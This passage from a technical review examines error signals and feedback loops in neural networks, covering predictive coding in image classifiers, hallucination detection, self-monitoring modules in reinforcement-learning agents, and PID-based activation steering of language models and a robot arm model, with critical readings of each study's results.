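- The feedforward term, with weight $\beta$, uses the original network $F_n$ to recompute the block's output from the current state of the block below.
- The feedback term, with weight $\lambda$, pulls the state towards $m_n$, the prediction from the block above.
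- The memory term keeps part of the current state.
- The error-correction term, with weight $\alpha$, changes the state so that it predicts the block below better. $E_{n-1}$ is the mean squared error of that prediction, and $\nabla E_{n-1}$ is its gradient with respect to $r_n$.

In Rao and Ballard's model, only errors travel upwards, so the error-correction term must supply all the information about the image. In Predify, the feedforward term supplies most of that information, and the error-correction term supplements it. Choksi and colleagues found that including the feedforward term made training more stable. Their standard settings were $\beta = 0.8$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$.

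Before the first update, the modified network gives the same answers as the original, so any later change in accuracy comes from the loop. Choksi and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to ImageNet's validation images and measured accuracy at the start and after 15 time steps.

| Noise level (standard deviation) | VGG16: start | VGG16: after 15 steps | EfficientNetB0: start | EfficientNetB0: after 15 steps |
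|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.50 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| 0.75 | 16.7% | 18.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 1.00 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 23.6% |

The largest gain was 6.6 percentage points, for EfficientNetB0 under the heaviest noise, but the network was still wrong on about three quarters of those images. EfficientNetB0 also lost 1.9 points on clean images and 1.4 points at the lowest noise level in the table, so the loop helped that network only on heavily degraded images. VGG16 gained less but lost almost nothing on clean images.

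The loop improves accuracy even though it compares its predictions with a noisy image, probably for the same reason as in the two-sensor example. The feedback layers had learned to reconstruct only clean images, so they reproduce the patterns of real photographs better than they reproduce random noise. In every block of both networks, the loop moved the activity caused by a noisy image closer to the activity caused by the clean version. The reconstructed images also became cleaner, but how much cleaner they became was a poor guide to the gain in accuracy. At the heaviest noise level in the table, the distance between the reconstruction and the clean image fell by about 6% in VGG16 and by less than 1% in EfficientNetB0, even though EfficientNetB0 gained far more accuracy.

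Choksi and colleagues then tested the loop on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. With the standard settings, the loop reduced errors for several kinds of random pixel noise but did not improve the average over all 19 kinds, which include blur and fog. Random noise disturbs the usual relations between neighbouring pixels, whereas a foggy picture still resembles a real photograph, so fog may produce little prediction error for the loop to use.

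The average did improve in both networks after the researchers tuned the settings on images with Gaussian noise. The tuned values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ differ from block to block, but $\alpha$ stayed at 0.01 in all of them. This suggests that the improvement came from a better balance between the other terms rather than from stronger error correction. Choksi and colleagues don't report results with the error-correction term switched off, so we can't tell how much it contributed to any of these gains.

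The loop also gave some protection against adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make a network give a chosen wrong answer. On average, the attacks succeeded less often over successive time steps, though both networks remained far less robust than those with the best specialised defences. The loop was harder to apply to ResNets, another family of image networks. It improved their resistance to noise when the researchers tuned it for each type of noise separately, but they struggled to find one group of settings that worked for every type. This limits the loop's practical value, because developers usually can't know in advance how a deployed system's input will be damaged.

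Prediction error can grow even as accuracy improves, as an earlier network by Wen and colleagues shows. They had trained all its weights, including the feedback weights, to classify small photographs correctly at the final time step. When Choksi and colleagues reran the code, the total prediction error grew over time instead of shrinking, while accuracy stayed near chance in the early steps and became good only in the last few. The network's reported advantage over an ordinary one also depended on a weak comparison. Small changes to the training schedule raised the ordinary network's accuracy from about 60% to 70%, and adding normalisation layers brought it level with the predictive-coding network, at 72%.

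### Prediction errors in language models

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, call this a form of predictive coding. But they point out that predictive coding uses errors both for inference, which quickly updates the current state, and for learning, which slowly changes the weights. Next-token training uses errors only for learning.

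An ordinary language model has no explicit loop that corrects a running estimate by the amount the last prediction missed. Most language models are transformers, which instead keep the earlier tokens available and draw on them again for each new prediction. When a transformer generates text, it also has nothing external to compare its prediction with, because the token it chooses becomes its next input. Jiang and Rao describe a similar state in a predictive-coding network. If the weight on input errors is zero, the network runs forward on its own predictions, which is useful for planning but leaves it unable to detect when it has drifted away from the world.

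The training error has the same limitation as the error in the worked example. It measures disagreement with the training text, so it can be low for a false statement that many people have written.

Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, uses a signal inspired by predictive coding to check finished answers. The detector receives a question, a passage of text and an answer, and has to decide whether the answer is a hallucination, meaning here that it is plausible but unfaithful to the passage. Its main signal, uptake, measures how much the passage changes the probability of the answer. In practice, Bhatt approximates it by a difference in log-probabilities:

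$$U \approx \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, passage}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

High uptake counts as a sign that the answer is factual. If the passage makes little difference, the model may have answered from memory or guessed. Uptake compares two predictions rather than a prediction and an outcome, so it is not strictly a prediction error.

The detector combines uptake with two checks on paraphrases of the answer's claims. One measures whether rewording a claim changes how well the passage seems to support it, and the other measures whether the reworded claim contradicts the answer. Bhatt tested the detector on 200 examples from a benchmark called HaluBench, half of them hallucinations. A fixed formula that needed no training reached an AUROC of 0.80. At its best threshold, it caught 75% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 18% of the factual answers.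 The best trained classifier, which used three more signals, reached 0.87. Entity-weighted uptake, which gives more weight to answers full of names and numbers, was the most useful signal across the trained models.

The trained score may be too high, because Bhatt describes no split between training and test examples. One of the additional signals also depends partly on passage length, and Bhatt doesn't report how well length alone would do. The fixed formula avoids the first problem, but its result depends heavily on how it combines the signals, since a simple average of them scored 0.48, no better than chance. Bhatt tested the formula only on these 200 examples.

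Another signal, the overlap between a model's explanations of the same claim, did not help to identify hallucinations. Bhatt had the model write several explanations of why a claim was true, expecting them to be less consistent when the claim was false. Bhatt suggests that a model asked to explain a false claim assumes the claim is true and invents consistent reasons for it.

Uptake can also be misleading. An answer that repeats a mistake in the passage has high uptake, while a right answer the model already knew has low uptake because the passage hardly changes its probability. This matters less on a benchmark where the passage is the standard of correctness than it would in ordinary use. The method detects suspect answers but does not correct them.

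### BriLLM-MetaPred: correcting the state of a language model

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BriLLM-MetaPred*, built a language model with a correction loop that can run while the model is in use. They present it as the first implementation of a mathematical theory of general intelligence, but they test it only as a small language model, with about 13 million parameters in the main versions. The model's working state is a grid of numbers, with 96 nodes of 132 numbers each in the English version. The network writes each new token into part of the grid, updates the whole grid repeatedly, and reads its prediction of the next token from the result.

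To measure its own consistency, the model copies its state and runs the copy forward without any new text. It then compares the copy after one step, $S^{(1)}$, with the copy after $K$ steps, $S^{(K)}$, where $K$ is 2 or 5. It uses the difference, or residual, to correct the state $S'$ that the next real step produces:

$$\Delta = S^{(K)} - S^{(1)}, \qquad S \leftarrow S' + \eta\Delta$$

A separate controller network, with about 10,000 parameters, decides whether to measure the residual, how far ahead to simulate and how strongly to correct (0, 0.25 or 0.5). Fixed limits then cap the correction at a quarter of the size of the change that the real step made. To save computation, the controller can have a small learned predictor estimate the residual without a simulation.

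Suppose one number in the state is 4 after one step and would be 5 after five steps. With a strength of 0.25 and no cap, the correction puts it at 4.25. So the correction moves the state part of the way towards where it was already heading. In Predify, the error involves an outside image, but here both sides of the comparison come from the model. If further steps would not change the state, the residual is zero, even when the prediction is wrong. Liu and colleagues say they do not assume that a smaller residual means a correct prediction.

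The controller's reward has similar limits. It depends mainly on whether corrections make the state more consistent and whether updates make the learned predictor more accurate, with a penalty for measurements and changes. In the English runs, the reward also included how well the model predicted the text, but with a weight of only 0.01.

Liu and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On English books, two runs of BriLLM-MetaPred with correction enabled reached perplexities of 229 and 249. Small GPT-style transformers of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, reached 279 in both runs. The two kinds of model also differ in architecture and training objectives, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the correction. In the Chinese writing samples, however, the transformer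 kept to the topic better. Given an opening about traditional Chinese medicine, BriLLM-MetaPred continued with repetitive phrases about affordable housing.

The ablations are more informative. The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and retrained it. They did this on Chinese news, training each version three times.

| Version | Perplexity (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 36.70 ± 0.83 |
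| No state correction or fast updates | 36.66 ± 0.60 |
| No training objective for a stable state | 36.68 ± 0.91 |
| One group of nodes disconnected | 37.89 ± 0.73 |

Fast updates are small, temporary weight changes the model makes while processing one text. Removing them together with state correction made no measurable difference. Removing the objective that trains the state to stay the same from one step to the next also made no measurable difference. However, Liu and colleagues disabled correction and fast updates in all four versions during the test. The result indicates that training with these mechanisms did not improve the model, but the test did not measure whether correction helps while it is running.

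The test used only one checkpoint, saved after 100 of the 788 training steps, when the perplexity was still about 5,000. Over 7,936 tokens, the model made 528 state corrections and 1,056 fast updates. Its average loss per token fell from 8.51219 to 8.51210, or about 0.001%, while peak memory use rose from about 112 to 175 megabytes. The system also blocked 64 corrections because the learned predictor's estimates of the residual were too inaccurate.

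Liu and colleagues suggest that these mechanisms help mostly by letting the model adapt during use. Testing this would require running the fully trained model with state correction on and off while keeping the fast updates the same, but they report no such comparison.

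## Connecting the monitor to an agent's decisions

An accurate error signal helps a system only if the system acts on it. An agent chooses its actions with a part of its network called the policy, and designers can connect a monitor to the policy in two ways. They can train the monitor alongside the policy and give the policy the monitor's output as an extra input, which it may learn to use or ignore. Or they can make a step of the decision depend on the monitor's output, so that the signal has an effect whether or not it is accurate.

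Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, built both versions of one small agent and compared them with agents that had no monitor.

### Monitors beside the policy

Xie's agent moves around a ring that contains five sources of food and two predators. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays put. It gains 1 point for food, loses 5 when a predator catches it, and loses more in a danger zone that regularly sweeps round the ring. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The network has three levels that update at different speeds, each with a state of 32 numbers, and the levels exchange information through a broadcast every ten steps.

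Three modules monitor these states:

- A metacognition module produces a confidence value and a surprise value, which is the error in a prediction of the network's own next state.
- A self-model predicts the network's states five steps ahead.
- A duration module estimates how much is happening, and adjusts how heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

During training, the agent minimises a weighted sum:

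$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{entropy}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{obs}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{surprise}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{self}}$$

The first term improves the choice of actions, the second keeps the agent trying varied ones, and the third trains a prediction of the next observation. The last two train the monitors. They are auxiliary losses, which train the network on something other than its main task. Both are prediction errors, as in the predictive-coding networks above, but they measure how badly the agent predicts its own state, not how badly it is doing. For example, the agent could predict its own state accurately and still be caught by a predator. Confidence has no training target of its own, so the formula doesn't directly train it to track success.

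Xie compared this agent, which has about 37,400 parameters, with three others: one with no modules and about 26,700 parameters, one with no modules but a larger network of 38,649 parameters, and one with the same modules trained on random targets. Self-monitoring was more likely to help in a second environment, where the predators alternated between fast and slow phases, 30% of the food was poisonous but looked the same as the rest, and the observations were noisy. The score is the total amount of food eaten during training divided by the total number of deaths. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 20 runs with different random seeds, and includes a rewired agent described below.

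| Version | Ordinary, 10,000 steps | Ordinary, 50,000 steps | Changing, 10,000 steps | Changing, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules beside the policy | 0.75 ± 0.32 | 1.34 ± 0.82 | 0.87 ± 0.18 | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
| Modules wired into decisions | not run | 1.56 ± 0.90 | 0.84 ± 0.19 | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| No modules | 0.74 ± 0.22 | 1.38 ± 1.02 | 0.90 ± 0.28 | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| Larger network, no modules | 0.86 ± 0.53 | 1.33 ± 0.94 | 0.93 ± 0.32 | 1.18 ± 0.40 |
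| Modules with random targets | 0.85 ± 0.36 | 1.21 ± 0.76 | 0.91 ± 0.22 | 0.98 ± 0.30 |

Modules beside the policy gave no significant benefit in any of the four settings. In a two-dimensional world, where the agents barely learned to survive, the modules may have hurt performance. Agents scored 0.041 with them and 0.057 without. Xie reports only that the modules didn't help, but with 20 runs of each and standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.019, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

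### Why the modules made no difference

The modules' outputs hardly varied. In one run that Xie examined in detail, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002 over 10,000 steps, and it was almost as flat in all 20 runs. Surprise rose to a plateau within about 200 steps and stayed there even when the agent died. The duration module barely moved the discount factor from its base value of 0.99, keeping it between 0.99009 and 0.99027 in the run Xie examined in detail.

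A constant signal can't inform a decision, but the policy might still have responded if the signal had moved. To find out, Xie moved it. Every 100 steps, the test shifted one module's output by 0.5, recomputed the probabilities of the agent's actions, and measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi'(a)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ before the shift and $\pi'(a)$ the probability after it. The divergence is zero if the shift changes nothing. For confidence, a shift of 0.5 is about 200 times the usual variation, yet the average divergence was below 0.00001. If the three actions start out equally likely, that amounts to moving less than 0.2 percentage points of probability from one action to another.

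Xie describes the test as rerunning only the policy's final layers, but the modules' outputs enter the network several layers earlier, along with the observation. The test might therefore have missed an effect that had to pass through the three levels, so the flat outputs are stronger evidence.

Xie's explanation is that the modules added no new information. They worked from the network's states, which come from observations the policy already had. That makes them much like Fleming and Daw's first-order observer.

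A module can still affect an agent that never reads its output, because the module's auxiliary loss changes weights that the two share. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained image and text classifiers to predict their own hidden activations as well as the right label. A network can get better at this by making its activations easier to predict. These networks did become simpler by two measures, both taken after the self-predicting outputs were removed. On handwritten digits, accuracy did not improve, and in the smallest networks it collapsed when self-prediction was weighted too heavily. Xie suspects that the auxiliary losses in the predator-prey agent similarly pull the shared levels towards states that are easy to predict and away from states that are useful for choosing actions.

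### Wiring the monitor into decisions

Xie then changed where the outputs go:

- Confidence sets exploration. The weight on the exploration term becomes $0.01 \times (1.5 - c)$, where $c$ is average confidence, so training encourages more varied actions when confidence is low.
- Surprise triggers the broadcast between levels, which now happens when surprise passes a learned threshold instead of every ten steps.
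- Self-predictions enter the policy. It receives the predicted future state of the slowest level, along with a mix of the three current states, weighted by how predictable the self-model rates each one.

After 50,000 steps in the changing environment, the rewired agent scored 1.08 and the agent with modules beside the policy scored 0.90. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). The p-value is 0.06, so a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if rewiring had no effect. The rewired agent scored higher in 13 of the 20 seeds.

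But the agent with no modules scored 1.03, and against it the rewired agent's advantage shrinks to $d = 0.15$ ($p = 0.67$). The larger network without modules scored highest, at 1.18, though its lead over the rewired agent could also easily be due to chance ($p = 0.40$). Rewiring may therefore have only undone harm from the modules. Even that harm is uncertain, since the difference between having modules beside the policy and having none had a p-value of 0.14.

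Xie ran the rewired agent in three settings, and this was its best result against the version with modules beside the policy. After 10,000 steps in the same environment, it had the lowest score of the five versions. But 20 runs can't rule out a real benefit. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the rewired agent's advantage over the version with no modules goes from about −0.16 to +0.26, so the data are consistent with anything from a 15% loss to a 25% gain.

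Xie also rewired one connection at a time. Sending self-predictions to the policy gave a score of 1.04, compared with 0.96 for the confidence connection and 0.94 for the surprise connection. The self-prediction connection is also the only one that enlarges the policy, doubling its input from 32 numbers to 64 and adding about 1,000 weights. Xie notes that the study lacks a control that feeds the policy random features of the same size, which would show whether the content of the predictions matters.

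Confidence may have varied too little for its connection to exploration to have much effect. If confidence stayed at 0.47, the new formula would multiply exploration by a constant 1.03. Xie doesn't report how much confidence varied after the rewiring. The exploration term is also part of the training objective, so confidence influenced what the agent learned but didn't directly affect its choice of any one action.

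When an agent's decisions depend on a signal, an inaccurate signal can make them worse. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), one AI agent passes its confidence to another. Calibration training teaches the first agent to give confidence values that match how often it is right. In one scenario, the second agent was less accurate when it received confidence values from a first agent without this training than when it received none.

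The signal must also be informative when the agent has to decide. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracks the stated confidence of language-model agents through long tasks. In runs that ended correctly, confidence at the last step was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run, and in failed runs it was 6 points below. Because the two groups separated late, a rule that used confidence to abandon bad runs early would have had little information to distinguish them from good ones.

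### A self-model that serves report

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, removed a monitor from agents that had learned to use one. The agents moved through a small grid world, saw a noisy cue and had to say which of two types it was. On half the trials they also gave a confidence rating, which served as a bet. A rating above 0.5 won a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong, and a lower rating scored nothing.

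In Phua's agents, a self-model compressed 89 numbers about the agent's state, including its intended action, into a summary, which was the only input to the confidence output. Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that solves the task, and trained their confidence output on labels for whether the agent's own decision was correct. These labels gave the error signal a clear standard, which Xie's confidence value lacked.

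Across 20 trained agents, replacing the summary with zeros barely changed accuracy, which went from 88.5% to 88.2%, but the AUROC of the confidence ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance level. The agents used the self-model to report their confidence, but it didn't improve their performance.

Much of this follows from the wiring. Phua had the policy bypass the self-model in this experiment, so removing the self-model could not directly affect accuracy. The confidence output then received only zeros, so it could not distinguish one trial from another and settled at about 0.54 on every trial. The 0.92 is more informative. It shows that a self-model, given labels, can learn to pick out an agent's likely errors without making the agent any better at avoiding them. The experiment doesn't show that report and performance would separate in an agent that wasn't designed to keep them apart.

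In another experiment, Phua added noise to the agents' working memory. Agents without a self-model fell to 75% accuracy at a noise level of 0.04, while agents with one stayed above 80% at 0.5. The robustness remained when Phua switched the self-model off and let the policy read the memory directly, so it did not depend on the self-model still running. Training with a self-model may have made the memory more resistant to noise, much as self-prediction simplified the networks of Premakumar and colleagues.

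Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a language model's decision to decline a question depended on its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. They then used a vector derived from the model's confident and unconfident trials to lower or raise its confidence on 500 new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of them when its confidence was lowered and 7.0% when it was raised. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with lowered confidence and 53.7% with raised confidence, as one would expect if raising its confidence led it to attempt questions it had reason to decline.

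However, the vector reflects more than confidence. The researchers ranked trials by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of declining, so adding the vector may partly push Gemma towards answering regardless of how sure it is.

### A corrective loop with an external error

A robot's sensors can measure where its joints are, which provides a standard outside its network. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) froze policies that had learned to move simulated robots, then introduced faults such as weaker motors, stiffer joints or more friction. Their controller's design is based on the cerebellum, a part of the brain that makes fast corrections to movement.

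Before any fault, the researchers record the joints' positions and velocities while the robot moves normally. Afterwards, the controller compares each joint with the recording at the same phase of the stride. With $e$ for the difference in position and $\dot{e}$ for the difference in velocity, the error is $r = \dot{e} + \Lambda e$, where $\Lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. The controller adds a correction to the policy's action and adjusts its own weights $W$ at each step:

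$$a = a_{\text{policy}} + g\,W\Phi, \qquad \Delta W = \eta\,\frac{r\,\Phi^{\top}}{\lVert\Phi\rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $\Phi$ is a list of features computed from the recent movement, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gain $g$ sets the strength of the correction. It rises when average reward has fallen well below its best level, and otherwise decays towards zero. The controller applies the correction after the policy has chosen an action, so the policy can't bypass it.

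The table gives the average total reward at one moderate level of each fault, first for the frozen policy alone and then with the controller.

| Robot | Weaker motors | Stiffer joints | More friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,612 → 7,239 (+100%) | 5,093 → 7,502 (+47%) | 11,958 → 19,517 (+63%) |
| Ant | 4,542 → 5,622 (+24%) | 3,816 → 4,728 (+24%) | 3,796 → 4,551 (+20%) |
| Humanoid | 8,168 → 13,981 (+71%) | 10,108 → 15,282 (+51%) | 11,099 → 19,825 (+79%) |

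The gains in the paper's abstract, 66% for HalfCheetah and 53% for Humanoid, match none of these entries. Rewards also varied widely between runs, and Ant's gains under stiffer joints and more friction are small compared with that variation. A rival system that had trained on the same kinds of fault and estimated which one it faced did better on HalfCheetah with weaker motors (7,548) and stiffer joints (8,810). Under some of the most severe faults on Ant and Humanoid, the controller did worse than the frozen policy alone.

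A good error signal was not enough by itself. A simpler controller that used the same tracking error raised HalfCheetah's reward by 11% with weaker motors and 8% with stiffer joints, but lowered it by 2% with more friction. With weaker motors, the most important part of the full controller was the one that regulates the correction by tracking reward. Removing it lowered the score from 7,239 to 5,843.

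The tracking error also counts any departure from the healthy stride as a mistake, even when the departure is useful. A robot with one weak leg might do best with a limp, which the controller would try to correct. A fixed cap on the size of the correction limits the damage when the healthy stride is the wrong standard.

Internal signals may also work when they control something directly. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes an agent whose learning rate responds to signs that its training has become unstable. The agent recovered better from moderate collapses in performance. The experimenters caused these collapses by disturbing the agent's internals, which guaranteed there was something to correct.

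### Controls for a claimed benefit

The monitor's signal is only one possible reason why an agent with a monitor outperforms one without. Testing each of the other possible reasons requires a separate comparison.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same agent with no monitor | The new wiring only repairs harm that the monitor did |
| A network of equal size with no monitor | Extra weights help, whatever they compute |
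| The same modules trained on random targets | Any auxiliary loss would help |
| A random or shuffled signal through the same connection | The connection helps, whatever signal it carries |
| Shifting the signal in the trained agent | The policy ignores the signal |
| Removing the monitor after training | The benefit arose in training and no longer needs the monitor |

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* that nine language models gave confidence ratings that predicted their accuracy, but did not consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low. The researchers therefore wrote a program that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence ratings to decide whether the model should retry a question. On 100 questions, accuracy was 44% with a single attempt, 47% with the program, and 45.7% with random retries that averaged the same number of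 attempts. Random retries therefore achieved more than half of the gain, and the interval around the 47%, from 37% to 57%, is too wide to show whether the confidence ratings produced the rest. Cao and colleagues report a larger gain on 1,859 questions, from 48.3% to 56.9%, but they ran the random comparison only on the 100.

These comparisons also need enough runs. An experimenter needs about 42 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of $d = 0.62$ at the usual 5% threshold, and about 700 of each for an effect of $d = 0.15$.

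## Adjusting activations by feedback

The fault-recovery controller of Jayasinghe and colleagues compared a robot's joints with a recording of healthy movement and corrected the policy's actions. A feedback controller can also work on a network's activations. It measures the network's state or the resulting behaviour, compares the measurement with a target, and adds a correction. The size of the correction depends on how far the system still is from the target, whereas in ordinary steering researchers choose the size of the added vector in advance.

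### Why a proportional correction falls short

PID control, the engineering method that Millidge and colleagues relate to predictive coding, adds up three terms. Let $e_k$ be the error at step $k$, meaning the target minus the measured state. The correction is

$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e_j + K_d\,(e_k - e_{k-1})$$

where the gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set the strength of each term.

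- The proportional term responds to the current error.
- The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing for as long as the state stays on the same side of the target.
- The derivative term responds to the change in the error since the last step. It weakens the correction when the error is already shrinking quickly, which can limit overshoot.

Suppose the state is a single number, and something in the network pushes it 0.1 away from the target at every step. Then

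$$e_{k+1} = e_k - u_k + 0.1$$

With a proportional gain of 0.5 and no other terms, each correction removes half of the error, and the disturbance then adds 0.1. The state settles 0.2 from the target, where the correction (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1) equals the disturbance. If the error were smaller, the correction would be too weak to cancel the disturbance, and the error would grow again. The table compares this loop with one that also has an integral gain of 0.1.

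| Step | Error, proportional term only | Error, with integral term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| Many | 0.20 | 0 |

In the second loop, the sum of past errors eventually settles at 1. The integral term then supplies 0.1 × 1, which cancels the disturbance even though the current error is zero. When the state first reaches the target, though, the sum is still close to 2, so the correction makes the state overshoot before returning.

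Raising the proportional gain shrinks the gap but can't close it. A gain of 1 leaves an error of 0.1, and with a gain above 2 the state swings further from the target at every step. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) gives the general formula for the remaining error:

$$e_\infty = \frac{c}{1-\gamma+bK_p}$$

Here $c$ is the constant push away from the target, $\gamma$ is the share of the state that carries over from one step to the next, and $b$ is how strongly steering moves the state. In the worked case, $\gamma = b = 1$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the error vanishes only if the unsteered model would settle at the target.

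### PID steering of language models

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) apply this to a language model in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* by treating the model's layers as the steps of the loop. They use one set of prompts for the desired behaviour and another for the unwanted behaviour, and define the error at a layer as the average activation over the desired set minus the average over the unwanted set. Several common steering methods add a multiple of this difference, so Nguyen and colleagues classify them as proportional controllers and predict that these methods will leave a lasting error.

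Nguyen and colleagues checked the prediction in a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and in a trained model with 3 billion parameters, by tracking the part of the error that kept its original direction. With proportional steering, this part levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term made the overshoot smaller. But activations have thousands of dimensions, and they prove that the integral term can cancel a disturbance only in the directions that a correction can reach through the next layer.

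Their main harmless application was making text less toxic. They gave two models 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, then had a classifier and a larger language model judge the results. They added the other two terms to the proportional method shown in the table. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, included to detect damage to the model's other abilities.

| Model and measure | Unsteered | Proportional | PID |
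|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B: toxic, by classifier | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Gemma2-2B: toxic, by language model | 14.17% | 3.70% | 3.40% |
| Gemma2-2B: MMLU accuracy | 53.1% | 51.8% | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B: toxic, by classifier | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama3-8B: toxic, by language model | 15.81% | 5.73% | 4.90% |
| Llama3-8B: MMLU accuracy | 65.3% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

PID steering cut the toxicity rate measured by the classifier about eightfold in both models, but proportional steering alone achieved most of that reduction. PID's further improvement on this measure is about as large as the measurement uncertainty. The language model's judgements varied less between runs and show a clearer, though still modest, advantage for PID. In a separate sweep of the gains on Gemma2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off, which suggests that the integral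 term contributed to the reduction.

Nguyen and colleagues also steered FLUX.1-Schnell, an image generator, towards "cyberpunk" and "steampunk" styles. At medium steering strengths, PID produced more of the style than the proportional method did, but its images matched their captions slightly less well.

Nguyen and colleagues use feedback only when computing the steering vectors. They compute the vectors layer by layer on the training prompts, taking into account the corrections at earlier layers, and then apply the same vectors to every new prompt. The loop therefore corrects an average over the training prompts and cannot respond when a particular prompt leaves the model unusually far from the target. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which steers a model that composes music, tries both this layer-by-layer design and one that runs across generation steps. In the second design, the controller measures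 the activation of a musical feature as the model composes and adjusts the steering at each step.

### The target decides what counts as an error

In all of these systems, "error" means distance from a behaviour that someone has chosen. The toxicity target does not depend on whether a sentence is true, so a model could meet it exactly and still give a wrong answer. The target can also be a bad one, as in *Noise Out, Bias In*, where the controller is meant to inject a chosen bias into a language model.

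Such a loop corrects mistakes only if its target tracks correctness. Correctness probes offer an obvious target, but Kirin and Yuan and colleagues found that steering along the probes' directions did little to improve answers. PID control alone would not solve that problem, because building up a correction through the integral term helps only if the correction works.

### Steering a robot's network as it moves

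A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the movements of a robot arm. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model called OpenVLA to make the arm move higher or faster. At each step, their method measures the arm's height or speed in real time, compares it with a target, and changes activations inside the network.

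The researchers selected ten neurons associated with the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". Earlier work had held such neurons at a constant value throughout a task. The PID controller instead sets all ten to the same value, between 0 and 20, and recalculates it at every step. Its target is either twice the arm's starting height or a speed of 30 centimetres per second. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, sets each neuron separately. The researchers trained a separate version of this controller for each task, with a reward that combines height or speed with success at the task.

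The table gives averages over four groups of simulated tasks, such as picking up a book and putting it in a compartment.

| Measure | Unsteered | Constant value of 20 | PID | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success, steering height | 71.4% | 27.4% | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| Average height | 79.2 cm | 75.6 cm | 79.1 cm | 78.7 cm |
| Task success, steering speed | 71.4% | 1.8% | 72.5% | 76.1% |
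| Average speed | 14.2 cm/s | 12.3 cm/s | 14.3 cm/s | 14.2 cm/s |

Babu and colleagues emphasise that feedback preserved task success, while strong constant steering ruined it. But under feedback the arm also moved at almost the same height and speed as with no steering, so it is unsurprising that its success rate was preserved. They argue that averages hide the effect, because the arm has to come down and stop to grasp things. But their alternative measures also hardly changed under PID. For example, the height that the arm exceeded 5% of the time changed by no more than 5 millimetres in any group of tasks.

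The choice of neurons may be part of the reason. The search covered words for all six directions, and the PID controller sets every neuron to the same value, so some neurons may have opposing effects. Strong constant steering lowered the arm on average instead of raising it, which fits this explanation.

A smaller test on other pick-and-place tasks gives better evidence for the method. PID raised average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 centimetres per second and the success rate from 40% to 46%. The trained controller raised them to 21.4 centimetres per second and 49%. Constant steering reached 25.2 centimetres per second, but only 15% of its attempts succeeded. The trained controller's higher success rates don't show that moving faster helps, because its reward included success. A controller rewarded for success alone would be the right comparison.

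One of the tasks, putting a mug in a microwave, also shows why reaching the target can be a mistake. With constant steering, the robot lifted the mug too high and hit the top of the microwave. The trained controller succeeded by reducing the steering while the mug went in, which moved the mug away from the target height.

### When the measurement is wrong

A feedback loop can remove the measured error and still leave a real one, as with the faulty sensor in the predictive-coding example. Measurements of a robot arm in a simulator are exact, but a controller for a property of a network's activations usually depends on a probe or some other estimate, and nobody knows the true value.

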